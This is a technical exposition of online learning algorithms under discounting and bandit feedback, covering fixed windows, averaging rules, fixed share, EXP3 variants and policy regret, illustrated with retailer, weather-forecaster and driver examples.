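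Adding a third baseline that stocks nothing would help, because it earns 0 in any environment. Its profits can differ from those of the replenishment rule by as much as 30, so the error bound rises to 5.1% of 30, or 1.52 a day. In the village, the worst average the guarantee allows improves from a loss of 5.65 a day to a loss of 1.52. In a town where one of the original rules does well, the guarantee weakens by 0.87 a day. The retailer can accept this trade-off without assigning a probability to either place, but only if she thinks of stocking nothing as an option.

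## Choosing how the agent forgets the past

Averaging over look-back lengths is one of several ways to keep an old record from outweighing recent evidence. An agent can also keep only a fixed number of past periods, erase its record on a schedule, gradually discount old rewards, or restore a little weight to every baseline each day. One of these methods fails at every setting, and another has a much lower error bound than the averaging rule, even though the methods look similar.

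### A fixed window

The most natural fix is to run exponential weights on only the last M periods. Suppose the weather forecaster uses a 30-day window and a very high learning rate, so each morning she forecasts whichever weather was more common in the window, or 0.5 if there is a tie. The weather follows a 90-day cycle. She works for 60 days, then takes 30 days off, when neither she nor the baselines earn anything.

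| Days | Weather | What the window holds | Forecaster earns | Rain baseline earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | rain | nothing on day 1, then only rain | 29.5 | 30 |
| 31–50 | sun | more rain until day 45, a tie on day 46, then more sun | 4.5 | 0 |
| 51–60 | rain | 10 rainy days and 20 sunny ones | 0 | 10 |
| 61–90 | days off | does not matter | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 34 | 40 |

Her mistakes on days 51–60 are the hardest to foresee. Each morning a new rainy day enters the window and an old one drops out, so the window still holds 10 rainy days and 20 sunny ones. She therefore forecasts sun on all ten days, and it rains on all of them. Her days off then clear the window, and the cycle can start again.

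A longer window doesn't help, because the cycle can grow with it. Schneider and Vodrahalli, who constructed this sequence, proved that the loss per period approaches 1/18, or 5.6% of the reward range, as M grows. This holds for every rule that puts nearly all its weight on the clear leader within its window. Lowering the learning rate increases the loss on this sequence.

Making the forecaster more patient by raising the discount factor δ doesn't help either. For any δ, the discounted shortfall against the Rain baseline, averaged over the 90 possible starting days, equals the average shortfall per day, so the forecaster is at least that far behind from at least one starting day. The error bound of a fixed window therefore never falls below about 5.6%, while the averaging rule's bound shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

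Zapechelnyuk (2008) showed an earlier version of this result in *Better-reply dynamics with bounded recall*. An agent that chooses only among actions that would have earned more than it did over the periods it remembers can fail, however long its memory is. Zapechelnyuk's example needs an opponent that responds to the agent's moves, whereas the 90-day cycle is fixed in advance.

In the same weather, a forecaster who averages over look-back lengths from 0 to 29 days, again with a very high learning rate, earns about 44 per cycle. This beats the Rain baseline's 40 because her short look-backs adjust within days of each change. Schneider and Vodrahalli saw the same pattern in a simulation of one such cycle over 1,000 periods. The windowed rule ended far behind the best baseline, the averaging rule finished well ahead of that baseline, and exponential weights on the full record roughly matched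 it. In a milder simulation, where one option's average reward drifted up and down, the windowed rule beat exponential weights on the full record, so an agent could use a fixed window for a long time without its flaw showing.

The flaw comes from ignoring the order of the days, and a cleverer formula can't remove it. Suppose a 30-day stretch with 10 rainy days and 20 sunny ones repeats forever. Every 30-day window holds the same mix, so a forecaster who only counts rainy and sunny days must make the same forecast every morning. To stay close to the Sun baseline, she has to forecast almost entirely sun. But on days 51–60 she sees exactly the same mix while it rains. She can do well in both environments only if she considers how recent the rainy days are.

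### What a limited memory costs

Some agents cannot choose how much they remember. Schneider and Vodrahalli mention organisations that must delete data after a set time, and language models limited to the text in a fixed context window. Their lower limit for agents that remember only M periods is of order 1/√M per period, which becomes √(ln n / M) with n baselines.

In M observations, an agent cannot reliably tell a baseline that averages 0.5 from one that averages 0.5 + 1/√M. An agent with a full memory would eventually be able to tell them apart. A forgetful agent may never be able to if every M informative periods are followed by M blank ones, when all rewards are zero, because it then starts each informative stretch with no memory of the earlier ones.

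An agent can reach this limit up to a constant factor by restarting exponential weights every M periods or by averaging over look-back lengths. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk published the averaging method seven years before Schneider and Vodrahalli presented it as new. The only difference is that the look-back lengths in Schneider and Vodrahalli's version run from 1 to M instead of from 0 to M − 1.

These results concern the average over a whole run, where restarting and averaging do equally well. A retailer who reviews her prospects every morning must also consider how badly the agent can do from the worst starting day.

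### Restarts and fading

*Approachability with bounded memory* (Lehrer and Solan, 2009) showed that agents with little memory can have almost no regret. Periodic restarts achieve this easily if the agent has a clock. Without one, an agent that remembers only its last k periods can't tell when it last restarted.

The working paper behind the article, *No-Regret with Bounded Computational Capacity* (Lehrer and Solan, 2003), has the agent mark the start of each block by playing one particular action about √k times in a row, which it never does at any other time. The agent can then find the start of the block from its recent actions. The marking wastes at most about 2√k of every k periods, a loss of the same order as the regret the agent would have had anyway.

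Exponential decay discounts old rewards gradually, without dividing time into blocks. After each period, the agent adds each baseline's latest reward to that baseline's running total, then multiplies the total by a decay rate slightly below 1. It then applies exponential weights to these totals. The agent has to store only one number per baseline, far fewer than the averaging rule requires.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk derived error bounds for both methods. For all three, the main term is ((1 − δ) ln n)^(1/3) multiplied by a constant, which is 1.717 for restarts, 1.5 for decay and 0.945 for averaging. With two baselines and 5% annual interest, the bounds are as follows.

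| Decisions | Averaging | Exponential decay | Periodic restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4.3% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Weekly | 8.3% | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| Monthly | 13.7% | 22.4% | 24.4% |

For the daily retailer, these figures apply if the agent restarts every 127 days, or if it multiplies the weight of past rewards by 0.994 each day, which halves a reward's influence in 116 days.

All of them are upper limits, so a higher figure may reflect a cruder proof instead of a worse rule. The proof for restarts assumes that the agent may lose the maximum every day from the start of counting until the next restart. But the limit on unlearning from the proof for the averaging rule caps that loss at about m/2. The main terms are then

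(ln n)/(ηm) + η/8 + (1 − δ)m/2,

which differs from the averaging rule's bound only in having m/2 where that has m/4. The best choice of η and m brings the constant down from 1.717 to 1.19. With the smaller terms included, a daily retailer who restarts every 264 days with η = 0.145 has an error bound of 5.5%. Averaging still comes out ahead, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk attribute the averaging rule's advantage over exponential decay mainly to their method of proof, which gives tighter bounds for plain sums than for weighted ones. Decay does better when rain follows a very long sunny spell. The forecaster's shortfall from the first rainy day is about 1.6% with the decay settings above and 2.9% with the averaging rule.

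### Forgetting too slowly or too fast

An agent that never forgets can't fix the problem by adjusting its learning rate over time. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* shows that many standard algorithms, including exponential weights with a falling learning rate, can beat the best single baseline over T periods by at most an amount of order √(T ln n). Over ten years of sun and ten of rain, such an algorithm can't earn much more than half of the possible total. If it earns nearly everything possible in the sunny decade, it can earn almost nothing in the rainy one.

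Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's lower bound of 1/2 for rules that never forget is the extreme case of a more general limit, which also covers rules of the same kind that forget slowly. For each such rule, let k be the length of a winning streak that always makes up for a bad past. If one baseline earns 1 and all the others earn 0 for k periods in a row, the agent then gives it at least as much weight as any other, whatever happened before. They prove that the error bound satisfies

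ε ≥ ½ (1 − δ^(k−1)).

Since k is the shortest streak that is always enough, there is some history after which k − 1 rainy days are too few. Until the streak is long enough, the agent gives the Rain baseline less than half the weight each day and loses more than half a unit per day.

At the daily retailer's interest rate, a rule with k equal to five years has an error bound of at least 11%. To match the averaging rule's bound of 4.3%, a rule must let a winning baseline catch up within about 660 days. In the weather example, the averaging rule does this in about three and a half months.

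The same theorem includes a limit for rules that forget too fast. Suppose each day is independently rainy with probability σ, which is above one half, so the Rain baseline is the better one. A run of k sunny days has probability (1 − σ)^k. After such a run the agent gives Sun at least half the weight, which costs it at least (2σ − 1)/2 on average the next day. Its average loss per day is therefore at least

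((2σ − 1)/2) × (1 − σ)^k.

This step is correct. The accepted manuscript of *Dynamic Benchmark Targeting* then chooses the σ that makes the loss largest, and concludes that ε ≥ 1/(2(k + 1) log(k + 1)). That doesn't follow. When k = 1, the expression is largest at σ = 3/4, where it equals 1/16, or 0.0625. The stated bound is 0.36. For general k, the best choice is σ = (k + 2)/(2(k + 1)), and the maximum is

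(k/(k + 1))^k / (2^(k+1) × (k + 1)).

This roughly halves each time k increases by 1. At k = 10 it is 0.000017, about a thousandth of the 0.019 in the manuscript.

The argument still supports the qualitative conclusion that k must grow indefinitely if the error bound is to approach zero as the discount factor δ approaches 1, because for any fixed k the loss is positive and doesn't depend on δ. The manuscript's formula would require k to be nearly proportional to 1/ε, while the corrected one requires k to grow only logarithmically in 1/ε. A different proof might establish a stronger limit. For agents that discard everything older than M periods, Schneider and Vodrahalli's limit of order 1/√M is already much stronger.

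### From interval regret to an error bound

All the bounds so far come from studying how long it takes an agent to unlearn the past. Computer scientists have approached the same problem through interval regret. As Yang and colleagues recount, Hazan and Seshadhri proposed in 2007 to judge an agent by its largest regret over any stretch of time. A single limit for every stretch can be too loose to be useful for short ones. A limit of 100, for example, guarantees nothing over 100 days, since an agent can't lose more than 1 a day. Daniely and colleagues therefore introduced "strongly adaptive" regret in 2015, with a separate limit for each length.

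A limit on interval regret gives an error bound when it holds for every length. In the formula that writes the agent's shortfall as a weighted sum of interval regrets, a stretch of L periods has the weight (1 − δ)² δ^(L−1). Suppose the regret over any L periods is at most A + BL, for some fixed numbers A and B. Adding up the weighted terms gives

ε = (1 − δ)A + B.

The fixed loss A barely matters to a patient agent because it is spread over the whole horizon, while the loss B recurs in full every period.

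### Fixed share

The fixed share algorithm, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1998, has an interval-regret limit of exactly this form. In a common version, the agent starts with a probability of 1/n for each baseline and does the following after every period.

1. Multiply each baseline's probability by e^(η × its latest reward), and divide by the sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.
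2. Multiply every probability by 1 − α, and then add α/n to each.

The first step applies the exponential weights update. The second takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among the n baselines, so no baseline's probability can fall below α/n, however long it has performed poorly.

The error bound follows from the proof of the whole-run bound with one change. Follow a single baseline over L periods starting at t0.

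- At the start, its probability is at least α/n.
- Each period multiplies this probability by at least (1 − α) × e^(η × its reward), divided by that period's growth factor.
- Hoeffding's lemma limits the growth factor to e^(ηm + η²/8), where m is now the agent's expected reward in that period.
- At the end, the probability is at most 1.

Let G be the baseline's total reward over the L periods and M the agent's. Together, the four facts give

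(α/n) × (1 − α)^L × e^(ηG) ≤ e^(ηM + η²L/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

G − M ≤ ln(n/α)/η + L × [ln(1/(1 − α))/η + η/8].

This has the form A + BL, so the error bound is

ε = [(1 − δ) ln(n/α) + ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + η/8.

It holds under the same conditions as the averaging rule's.

The best sharing rate is almost exactly α = 1 − δ. If C stands for the expression in square brackets, the best learning rate is η = √(8C), which gives an error bound of √(C/2). For the daily retailer with two baselines, α is 0.000137, C is 0.00145 and η is 0.108. The error bound is 2.7%, compared with 4.3% for the averaging rule. The next table uses 5% annual interest.

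| Decisions | Averaging, 2 baselines | Fixed share, 2 baselines | Averaging, 10 baselines | Fixed share, 10 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4.3% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Weekly | 8.3% | 6.4% | 12.5% | 7.0% |
| Monthly | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.6% | 13.5% |

Lengthening the list of baselines also raises the bound much less under fixed share. With a million baselines, the daily retailer's bound is 4.0%, compared with 11.9% under the averaging rule.

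The averaging rule's cube-root rate is therefore not the best possible. The fixed-share bound shrinks with the square root of 1 − δ, apart from a logarithmic factor. To halve this bound, the daily retailer would need about four and a half times as many decisions within the same horizon, compared with eight times as many for the averaging rule. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk compared their rule with four others, but not with fixed share.

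Fixed share does better because it caps a wrong baseline's lead directly, whereas the averaging rule limits that lead only by restarting its copies. Under fixed share, a baseline that starts from the lowest possible probability needs an advantage of only about ln(n/α)/η to become the favourite, which is 89 units of reward for the daily retailer. That advantage grows slowly as the agent becomes more patient.

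In the example of rain after a century of sun, fixed share's forecast chance of rain reaches 50% in about two months. The total shortfall from the first rainy day is about 0.9%, compared with 2.9% under the averaging rule. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk suggest that an agent should ignore sufficiently old observations altogether rather than give them tiny weights. Fixed share never discards an observation, yet its bound is lower.

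The fair-coin argument used for a run with a known end also limits how far the error bound can be improved here. If a coin decides the weather each day, the luckier baseline's average lead in discounted future reward is about 0.28 × √(1 − δ). For the daily retailer, this means no rule can guarantee an error below 0.33%, and the best possible bound for two baselines is between 0.33% and 2.7%. The argument shows that the square root is necessary, but it does not show whether the logarithmic factor is.

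Reducing the bound in percentage terms may still leave it too high to be useful. For the retailer, whose two rules never differ by more than 15 a day, the bound falls from 0.65 a day to 0.40, or 2.7% of that maximum gap. The investor who chose between cash and two all-or-nothing bets would need an average horizon of about 750,000 years, down from 140 million, to reduce her possible shortfall to what cash pays.

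### When the discount factor is uncertain

The retailer has to know δ to choose α and η, but she may not know what interest rate she'll face, or she may have partners with different rates. The fixed-share formula holds for any δ, α and η, so it shows how much a wrong guess weakens the guarantee. The table is for daily decisions and two baselines.

| Actual annual interest | Error bound with settings chosen for 5% | Error bound with settings chosen for the actual rate |
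|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 13.7% | 7.5% |

An error by a factor of two barely changes the bound, but an error by a factor of ten in either direction nearly doubles it. With the settings for 5%, the bound never falls below about 1.5%, however patient the retailer is, because the cost per period B stays fixed.

Strongly adaptive algorithms avoid choosing a horizon in advance. Like the averaging rule, they typically run many copies of a learning algorithm with different starting dates, but they shift weight towards the copies that have done well instead of weighting them all equally. To save computation, they keep only some of the copies running, roughly the logarithm of the number of periods so far. According to Yang and colleagues, the best rate for general convex losses comes from Jun and colleagues (2017),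 whose limit on regret over L periods in a run of T periods is of order √(L log T).

The constants in that limit are large. For losses between 0 and 1 and a run of twenty years, it is about 80√L. This exceeds L, the largest possible total loss, for any stretch shorter than about 6,400 days, so the limit is uninformative for the first seventeen and a half years after any given day. The corresponding limit for fixed share with the retailer's settings is about 89 + 0.015L, which becomes informative after three months. The strongly adaptive limit is lower only over very long stretches, because the fixed share limit keeps growing by about 0.015 per day.

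Recent work on discounted regret has the same aim for agents judged on their recent past. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (2025) covers a continuous range of discount factors with one algorithm, which runs copies of gradient descent, each tuned to a different discount factor, and combines them. Ordinary exponential weights can't easily combine them because it compares all the copies by a single measure, while each copy's guarantee uses its own discount factor. The paper therefore uses a specialised method that merges two copies at a time.

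Yang and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this machinery is unnecessary, because an existing strongly adaptive algorithm already has low discounted regret, at the same rate, for every discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Their proof evaluates the algorithm's bound on interval regret at the average length of the intervals that discounting produces, which is at most 1/(1 − δ). This works for any bound that grows more and more slowly as the interval length L increases, as √L does.

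Their approach also gives much lower limits for some curved losses, such as the squared error of a forecast. For these losses, discounted regret grows only with the product of the logarithms of 1/(1 − δ) and the length of the run. The retailer can't use this result, because her profit rises and falls in straight lines as her stock changes. If her interest rate stays between 2.5% and 10%, fixed share with the settings for 5% keeps her error bound below 4%. It needs no end date and stores only one number per baseline.

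## Running the agent when it sees only its own rewards

Fixed share updates its probabilities after every period using what each baseline would have earned. Under bandit feedback, the agent doesn't have those figures. For example, if the retailer counts only her sales, she can't work out what a stock of 10 would have earned on a day when she stocks 5 and sells out.

If the agent recorded a zero for every reward she didn't see, the rule she follows most often would look best only because she follows it most often. The standard fix is to scale up the rewards she does see.

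### Estimating the missing rewards

In each period the agent does the following.

1. Draw one baseline at random, using the current probabilities, and follow it.
2. Observe the reward and subtract it from 1 to get a loss.
3. Divide this loss by the probability with which it chose that baseline. The result is the baseline's estimated loss. Every other baseline gets an estimated loss of 0.
4. Update the probabilities as if the estimates were the real losses.

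Suppose customers want 5 units. The fixed-quantity rule stocks 5 and earns 0.7, a loss of 0.3. The replenishment rule stocks 10 and earns 0.5, a loss of 0.5. The retailer follows the fixed-quantity rule with probability 0.8.

| Rule she follows | Probability | Estimated loss, fixed quantity | Estimated loss, replenishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity | 0.8 | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 | 0 |
| Replenishment | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 |
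| Average over her draw | | 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 |

The estimates are wrong whichever rule she draws, but their averages equal the true losses. She sees the replenishment rule's loss on only one day in five, so she multiplies each loss she sees by five. This works for any probability p above zero, since p × (loss/p) equals the loss. Statisticians call these importance-weighted estimates.

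The agent can no longer average the baselines' recommendations. If she stocked the average, 7.5, she would not see what either baseline earns, so she has to choose one of them at random.

### EXP3 and EXP3.S

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, combined these estimates with exponential weights in an algorithm called EXP3, which estimates rewards instead of losses. With a small probability γ, EXP3 picks a baseline uniformly at random, and otherwise it draws one according to the weights. Without this exploration, an agent could stop following a baseline after a few poor rewards and never find out that the baseline had improved.

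For a run of known length T and n baselines, EXP3's expected regret is at most 2.63√(Tn ln n). With 10,000 periods and 10 baselines this is about 1,260, compared with 107 under full feedback. Part of the gap is unavoidable. Auer and colleagues proved that, in some environments, any algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(nT)/20 once T is at least n. Worst-case regret therefore grows with the square root of the number of baselines, whereas under full feedback it grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm.

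EXP3 never discounts old rewards, so it has the same weakness as exponential weights after a long sunny spell. A variant called EXP3.S adds a small fraction of the total weight to every baseline after each update, much as fixed share does. Auer and colleagues designed it to compete with sequences that switch between baselines. Their proof treats each stretch between switches separately and bounds regret over L periods by an expression of the form A + BL. This regret bound also gives an error bound, which is 14.8% for the daily retailer with two baselines when she tunes the algorithm to minimize it. With this tuning, she picks a rule at random on 4.3% of days.

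### The error bound for fixed share

Fixed share run on estimated losses does better. Counting losses or rewards gives the same result under full feedback, but not here, because an unseen baseline gets a zero, which is the best possible loss but the worst possible reward. An agent that counts losses therefore treats an untried baseline as perfect until it tries it, and it moves away from its current choice faster when that choice does badly.

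The proof for full feedback needs only one new step. Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies, because an estimated loss can be far larger than 1. Its replacement is the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for every x from zero upwards. If the agent chose its baseline with probability p and suffered a loss ℓ, the average of e^(−η × estimated loss) over the baselines is at most

e^(−ηℓ + η²ℓ²/(2p)).

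The last term can be large on a single day, but its average is limited. The agent chooses a baseline with probability p, so that baseline adds p × ℓ²/p = ℓ² to the average of ℓ²/p, which is at most 1. All n baselines together add at most n, the same limit that Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible*, give for EXP3. The noise term η/8 in the full-feedback bound therefore becomes ηn/2, and the rest of the proof stays the same:

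ε = [(1 − δ) ln(n/α) + ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηn/2.

The best sharing rate is again about 1 − δ. With the best learning rate, the bound is approximately

ε = √(2n(1 − δ)(ln(n/(1 − δ)) + 1)).

For the daily retailer with two baselines, η is 0.038 and ε is 7.6%. The table uses 5% annual interest.

| Decisions | Full feedback, 2 baselines | Bandit feedback, 2 baselines | Full feedback, 10 baselines | Bandit feedback, 10 baselines |
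|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 2.7% | 7.6% | 2.9% | 18.3% |
| Weekly | 6.4% | 18.2% | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Monthly | 12.2% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 85.5% |

The agent's bound is 2√n times as large when it sees only its own rewards. The lower limit proved by Auer and colleagues suggests that the missing information makes the √n unavoidable, while the factor of 2 may come from the cruder inequality. A list of ten baselines barely weakens the monthly guarantee under full feedback, but makes it nearly useless when the agent sees only its own rewards.

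The retailer's possible shortfall grows more in money than the percentages suggest, from 0.40 a day to 3.81. With full feedback, she could measure the error against the largest daily gap between her two rules, which is 15. Now a good day for the whole shop affects the estimate only for the rule she followed, so she has to use the full range of 50. On days when she stocks 10, her sales also show what a stock of 5 would have earned. The general bandit formula doesn't use this information, but she could use it to reduce the shortfall.

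The agent needs no separate exploration because the sharing step provides it. Suppose one baseline earns the maximum every day and the other earns nothing. Each day the sharing step moves about 0.00007 of the probability to the bad baseline, and nothing moves it back until the agent tries that baseline. The agent does so roughly once every five months, when the probability has reached about 1%. The estimated loss is therefore about 100, which removes nearly all of that probability at once. The agent loses about 0.7% of its reward to these trials.

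Schlag and Zapechelnyuk sketch a similar extension of their averaging rule. Their agent follows the rule on estimated rewards and, with some probability ν, picks a baseline at random. The accepted manuscript has two slips: it divides the reward by the recommended action instead of the probability of choosing it, and it gives each baseline a minimum probability of ν where it should be ν/n. It also gives no error bound. If the agent uses estimated losses, the argument from parallel copies leads to

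(ln n)/(ηm) + ηn/2 + (1 − δ)m/2,

plus at most the cost of any extra exploration. The last term is twice as large as under full feedback, because an unlucky estimate can give the wrong baseline a lead that lasts for the rest of a copy's run. For the daily retailer the best settings give 10.9%, so fixed share keeps its advantage.

### What the agent's luck can do

Because the agent chooses by lottery, all these bounds hold in expectation given the past. Luck matters more here than under full feedback, where an unlucky draw lost the agent one day's reward but left its weights unchanged. Here the draw also determines what the agent learns, so one misleading observation can affect its choices for months. Auer and colleagues note that the variance of an estimated reward can be close to 1/p, and that EXP3's actual regret may therefore reach the order of T^(3/4), even though its expected regret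 is of order √T.

Another variant, EXP3.P, reduces this risk by adding a bonus to the estimates of baselines that the agent rarely follows. With any chosen probability below 1, its regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithms. The constants in this bound are large. For 10,000 periods, 10 baselines and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 7,700, while the largest possible regret is 10,000.

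### Why the agent has to fix its horizon

Under full feedback, strongly adaptive algorithms have low regret over both short and long stretches, so they don't need to know the discount factor. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) proved in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that no algorithm can be strongly adaptive under bandit feedback.

Suppose baseline A earns 0.5 in every period and baseline B earns 0, so each trial of B adds 0.5 to the agent's regret. An agent whose expected regret over a million periods is at most 1,000 can try B at most 2,000 times on average. If the run is split into 4,000 stretches of 250 periods, at least one stretch has an expected number of B trials of at most 0.5. The agent therefore has at least a 50% chance of not trying B at all in that stretch.

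If B instead earns 1 during that stretch, the agent misses the change with a probability of at least one half and falls 125 behind. Its expected regret over the 250 periods is therefore at least 62.5, a quarter of the maximum. Longer runs don't help, because an agent with regret of order √T goes some stretch of order √T periods without checking B, and its regret there is proportional to the length of the stretch, not to the square root of the length. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) contains the same argument for a controller that incurs a fixed penalty for each observation.

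The contradiction arises because the agent must explore often to do well over short stretches and rarely to do well over long ones. Knowing the discount factor removes the contradiction. With the retailer's settings, fixed share on estimated losses has an expected regret of at most 252 + 0.042L over L days. This bound lets regret grow by 0.042 a day indefinitely, so the retailer can keep exploring at a steady rate, but it guarantees nothing useful for about the first nine months after any given day.

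By the same reasoning, no single bandit algorithm works well for all discount factors. If an algorithm doesn't take δ as an input and its error bound shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1, it must try B more and more rarely in the environment where A earns 0.5 and B earns 0. There are then arbitrarily long stretches in which it almost certainly never tries B. For any δ below 1, some stretch is long enough that, if B earns 1 throughout it, the agent's expected discounted average from the start of the stretch is nearly 0.5 below B's. Tossing a coin between the two baselines every day would give just as good a guarantee. The retailer therefore has to choose a horizon, but a rough guess is enough. If she uses the settings for 5% interest and the rate is actually 10%, her bound is 11.1%, compared with 10.4% under the best settings for 10%.

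One extra observation per period makes strongly adaptive regret possible again. Lu and colleagues let the agent follow one baseline and also observe the loss of another, chosen before either loss is known, so it can explore without giving up reward. Their algorithm's expected regret over any L periods is of order √(Ln), up to logarithmic factors. In earlier algorithms, the number of observations needed per period grew with the logarithm of the run's length.

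### Baselines with memory

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows what each baseline recommends today, even if it doesn't know what the baseline would have earned. Knowing the recommendations can let the agent use a long list of baselines without a large increase in regret. Auer and colleagues' EXP4 algorithm uses each reward to evaluate every baseline that recommended the action the agent took. Its regret bound grows with √(K ln n), where K is the number of actions and n the number of baselines. For 100 baselines that choose between two actions, this bound is about a seventh of the bound for EXP3 with each baseline treated as a separate option.

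A baseline whose advice depends on its own past results may be harder to consult. The retailer can keep track of a replenishment rule that restocks to 10 whenever the stock is below 6. If she stocks 5 and sells out, at least 5 customers came, so following the rule would have left at most 5 units, and it would restock. But if the rule restocks only below 3 and the day started with 10 units under it, its next order depends on exactly how many customers came. With 5 customers, 5 units would be left and the rule would order nothing, while with 10 it would restock to 10. She can't tell how many came, so she no longer knows what the rule would order.

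In *Chasing Ghosts*, Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz (2014) studied this problem for baselines with a limited number of internal states. The state determines the baseline's action, and the reward it receives determines its next state. Their example is a driver who chooses among three routes every day and learns only how satisfactory the chosen route was, on a scale from 0 to 1. A friend recommends a policy based on yesterday's reward: take route 1 if it was within 1/6 of 1/2, route 2 if it was more than 1/3 from 1/2, and route 3 otherwise. The friend doesn't say which route to take on the first day, so there are three baselines, one for each starting route.

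Once the driver departs from a baseline, he can't tell which route it would take next, because that depends on a reward he didn't see. The route after that depends on the next unseen reward, and so on. This happens even though these baselines have a memory of only one day. Even if one baseline earned 1 every day and the other two earned 0, the driver could never find out which one earned 1.

The driver can still guess the best baseline and its current state. With n baselines of S states each, a random guess at both is right with probability 1/(nS), or one in nine for the driver. A correct guess stays correct for as long as he follows it, because he then sees the same rewards the baseline would get. Feige and colleagues' algorithm uses this fact.

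1. Choose a block length at random from a list of widely spaced lengths, and divide the run into blocks of that length and each block into equal parts.
2. At the start of a block, guess a baseline and a state, follow them for one part and record the average reward. Repeat this with new guesses until one of them was very probably right.
3. Take the highest average recorded as the target. Keep following a guess while it earns close to the target, and guess again when it doesn't.
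4. After many failed guesses, lower the target to the next highest average. Start afresh in the next block.

A wrong guess that meets the target does no harm, since the driver still gets a good reward. The method fails if the best baseline's reward changes a lot within a block, because the target then no longer reflects what that baseline earns. Feige and colleagues prove that in any long enough sequence of rewards, the rewards are nearly steady within most blocks at most block lengths, since each length at which they vary a lot uses up part of a fixed total amount of variation. A randomly chosen length therefore usually works.

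It works very slowly, because the number of available lengths grows only with log T. The expected regret is of order

√(nS) × T log log T / (log T)^(1/4).

Regret per period goes to zero, but the formula is useless for any realistic number of periods. If we use natural logarithms and set the unstated constant to 1, the driver's regret bound falls below the trivial bound of T only when T has nearly two million digits.

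A much better algorithm can't exist, at least for very long runs. Feige and colleagues prove that in the driver's problem, every algorithm has regret of at least order T/(log T)^(3/2) on some sequence of rewards. In their construction, the rewards fluctuate at many time scales at once and hide the best baseline's small, steady lead, so the driver can't tell whether he is following that baseline. Under full feedback, he could simulate all three baselines, and his regret would be of order √T. But the lower limit has a tiny constant. In the simplified two-option problem from which they derive it, the limit for 7,300 days, or twenty years, is about 0.02 units of reward. Good performance over that period may therefore be possible, but no one has a useful guarantee of it.

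### Keeping track of the baselines

The safest approach is to run every baseline in parallel, on paper or in simulation, and log its state in every period, even when the agent follows a different one. This requires the agent to observe whatever each baseline would have observed. The driver can look up travel times on the other two routes. The retailer can record how many customers she turned away, which also gives her full feedback and lowers her bound from 7.6% back to 2.7%.

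If the agent can't observe those inputs, it can choose baselines whose state depends only on things it sees regardless of its actions, such as the date or a published price. It can also give each baseline a scheduled reset. Suppose every rule on the retailer's list returns to a known starting state each Monday, and she can start the week with the stock that any rule requires. She can then choose a rule on Monday, follow it all week and treat the week's reward as a single observation. Her error bound is the one for weekly decisions, about 18% with two baselines, measured against the resetting versions of the rules.

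## Checking whether the agent's actions change its future

All the error bounds so far compare the agent with its baselines on the same sequence of states. If five customers come today whether the retailer stocked 5 or 10 last week, she can tell from her log of what each rule would have earned how much she gave up by not following it. In a reactive environment, where the agent's actions change later rewards or observations, the bounds still hold because their proofs cover every sequence of states, including one that the agent brought about. But the retailer can no longer tell from the bounds or her log whether she would have earned more by following a baseline.

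### A first guess that decides the future

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk give an extreme example that applies to the weather forecaster. A coin toss determines the weather on day 1. If she forecasts it exactly right, the same weather continues forever. Otherwise, a new coin toss determines the weather on each later day. One of the two constant baselines, always Rain or always Sun, is right on day 1, so an agent that followed it from the start would earn 1 every day.

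The forecaster doesn't know which baseline that is, so she can guarantee only 1/2, by forecasting 0.5 every day. If she guessed one of them, she would be right half the time, and her average over the first coin toss would rise to about 0.75. But after a wrong guess she can't get more than 0.5 a day on average, however patient she is.

Fixed share starts with equal weights, so its first forecast is 0.5. Because that forecast isn't exactly right, the weather becomes random forever. The forecaster then earns about 0.5 a day. Each baseline also earns about 0.5 a day on the random weather she has caused, and her error bound of 2.7% holds. Yet she is about 50% behind what one of the baselines would have earned if she had followed it from the start.

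### Three comparisons

Three questions that have the same answer when the environment doesn't react can have different answers when it does, as a less extreme example shows. Suppose the retailer has a small rule of stocking 5 units a day and a large rule of stocking 10. Ten customers come each day until the shop turns someone away. After that, only five come until the shop has stocked 10 units every day for a year, when the others return. The retailer has stocked 5 units every day since the first, earning 15 a day. How much better would the large rule be?

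| Comparison | Large rule, profit per day | Retailer, profit per day | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the demand that occurred | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Followed from the start | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Followed from today on | 28.78 | 15 | 13.78 |

On the demand that occurred, the large rule would sell 5 units a day and store 5. The retailer therefore appears to be 10 a day ahead, and fixed share would keep her close to the small rule indefinitely. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to the agent's actual actions while the agent secretly takes different ones.

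If the agent had followed the large rule from the start, it would never have turned anyone away. Arora and colleagues define "policy regret" as the total reward that the best baseline would have collected if the agent had followed it from the first period, with the environment reacting to the baseline's actions, minus the agent's own total. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same comparison for opponents who adapt to the agent's policy.

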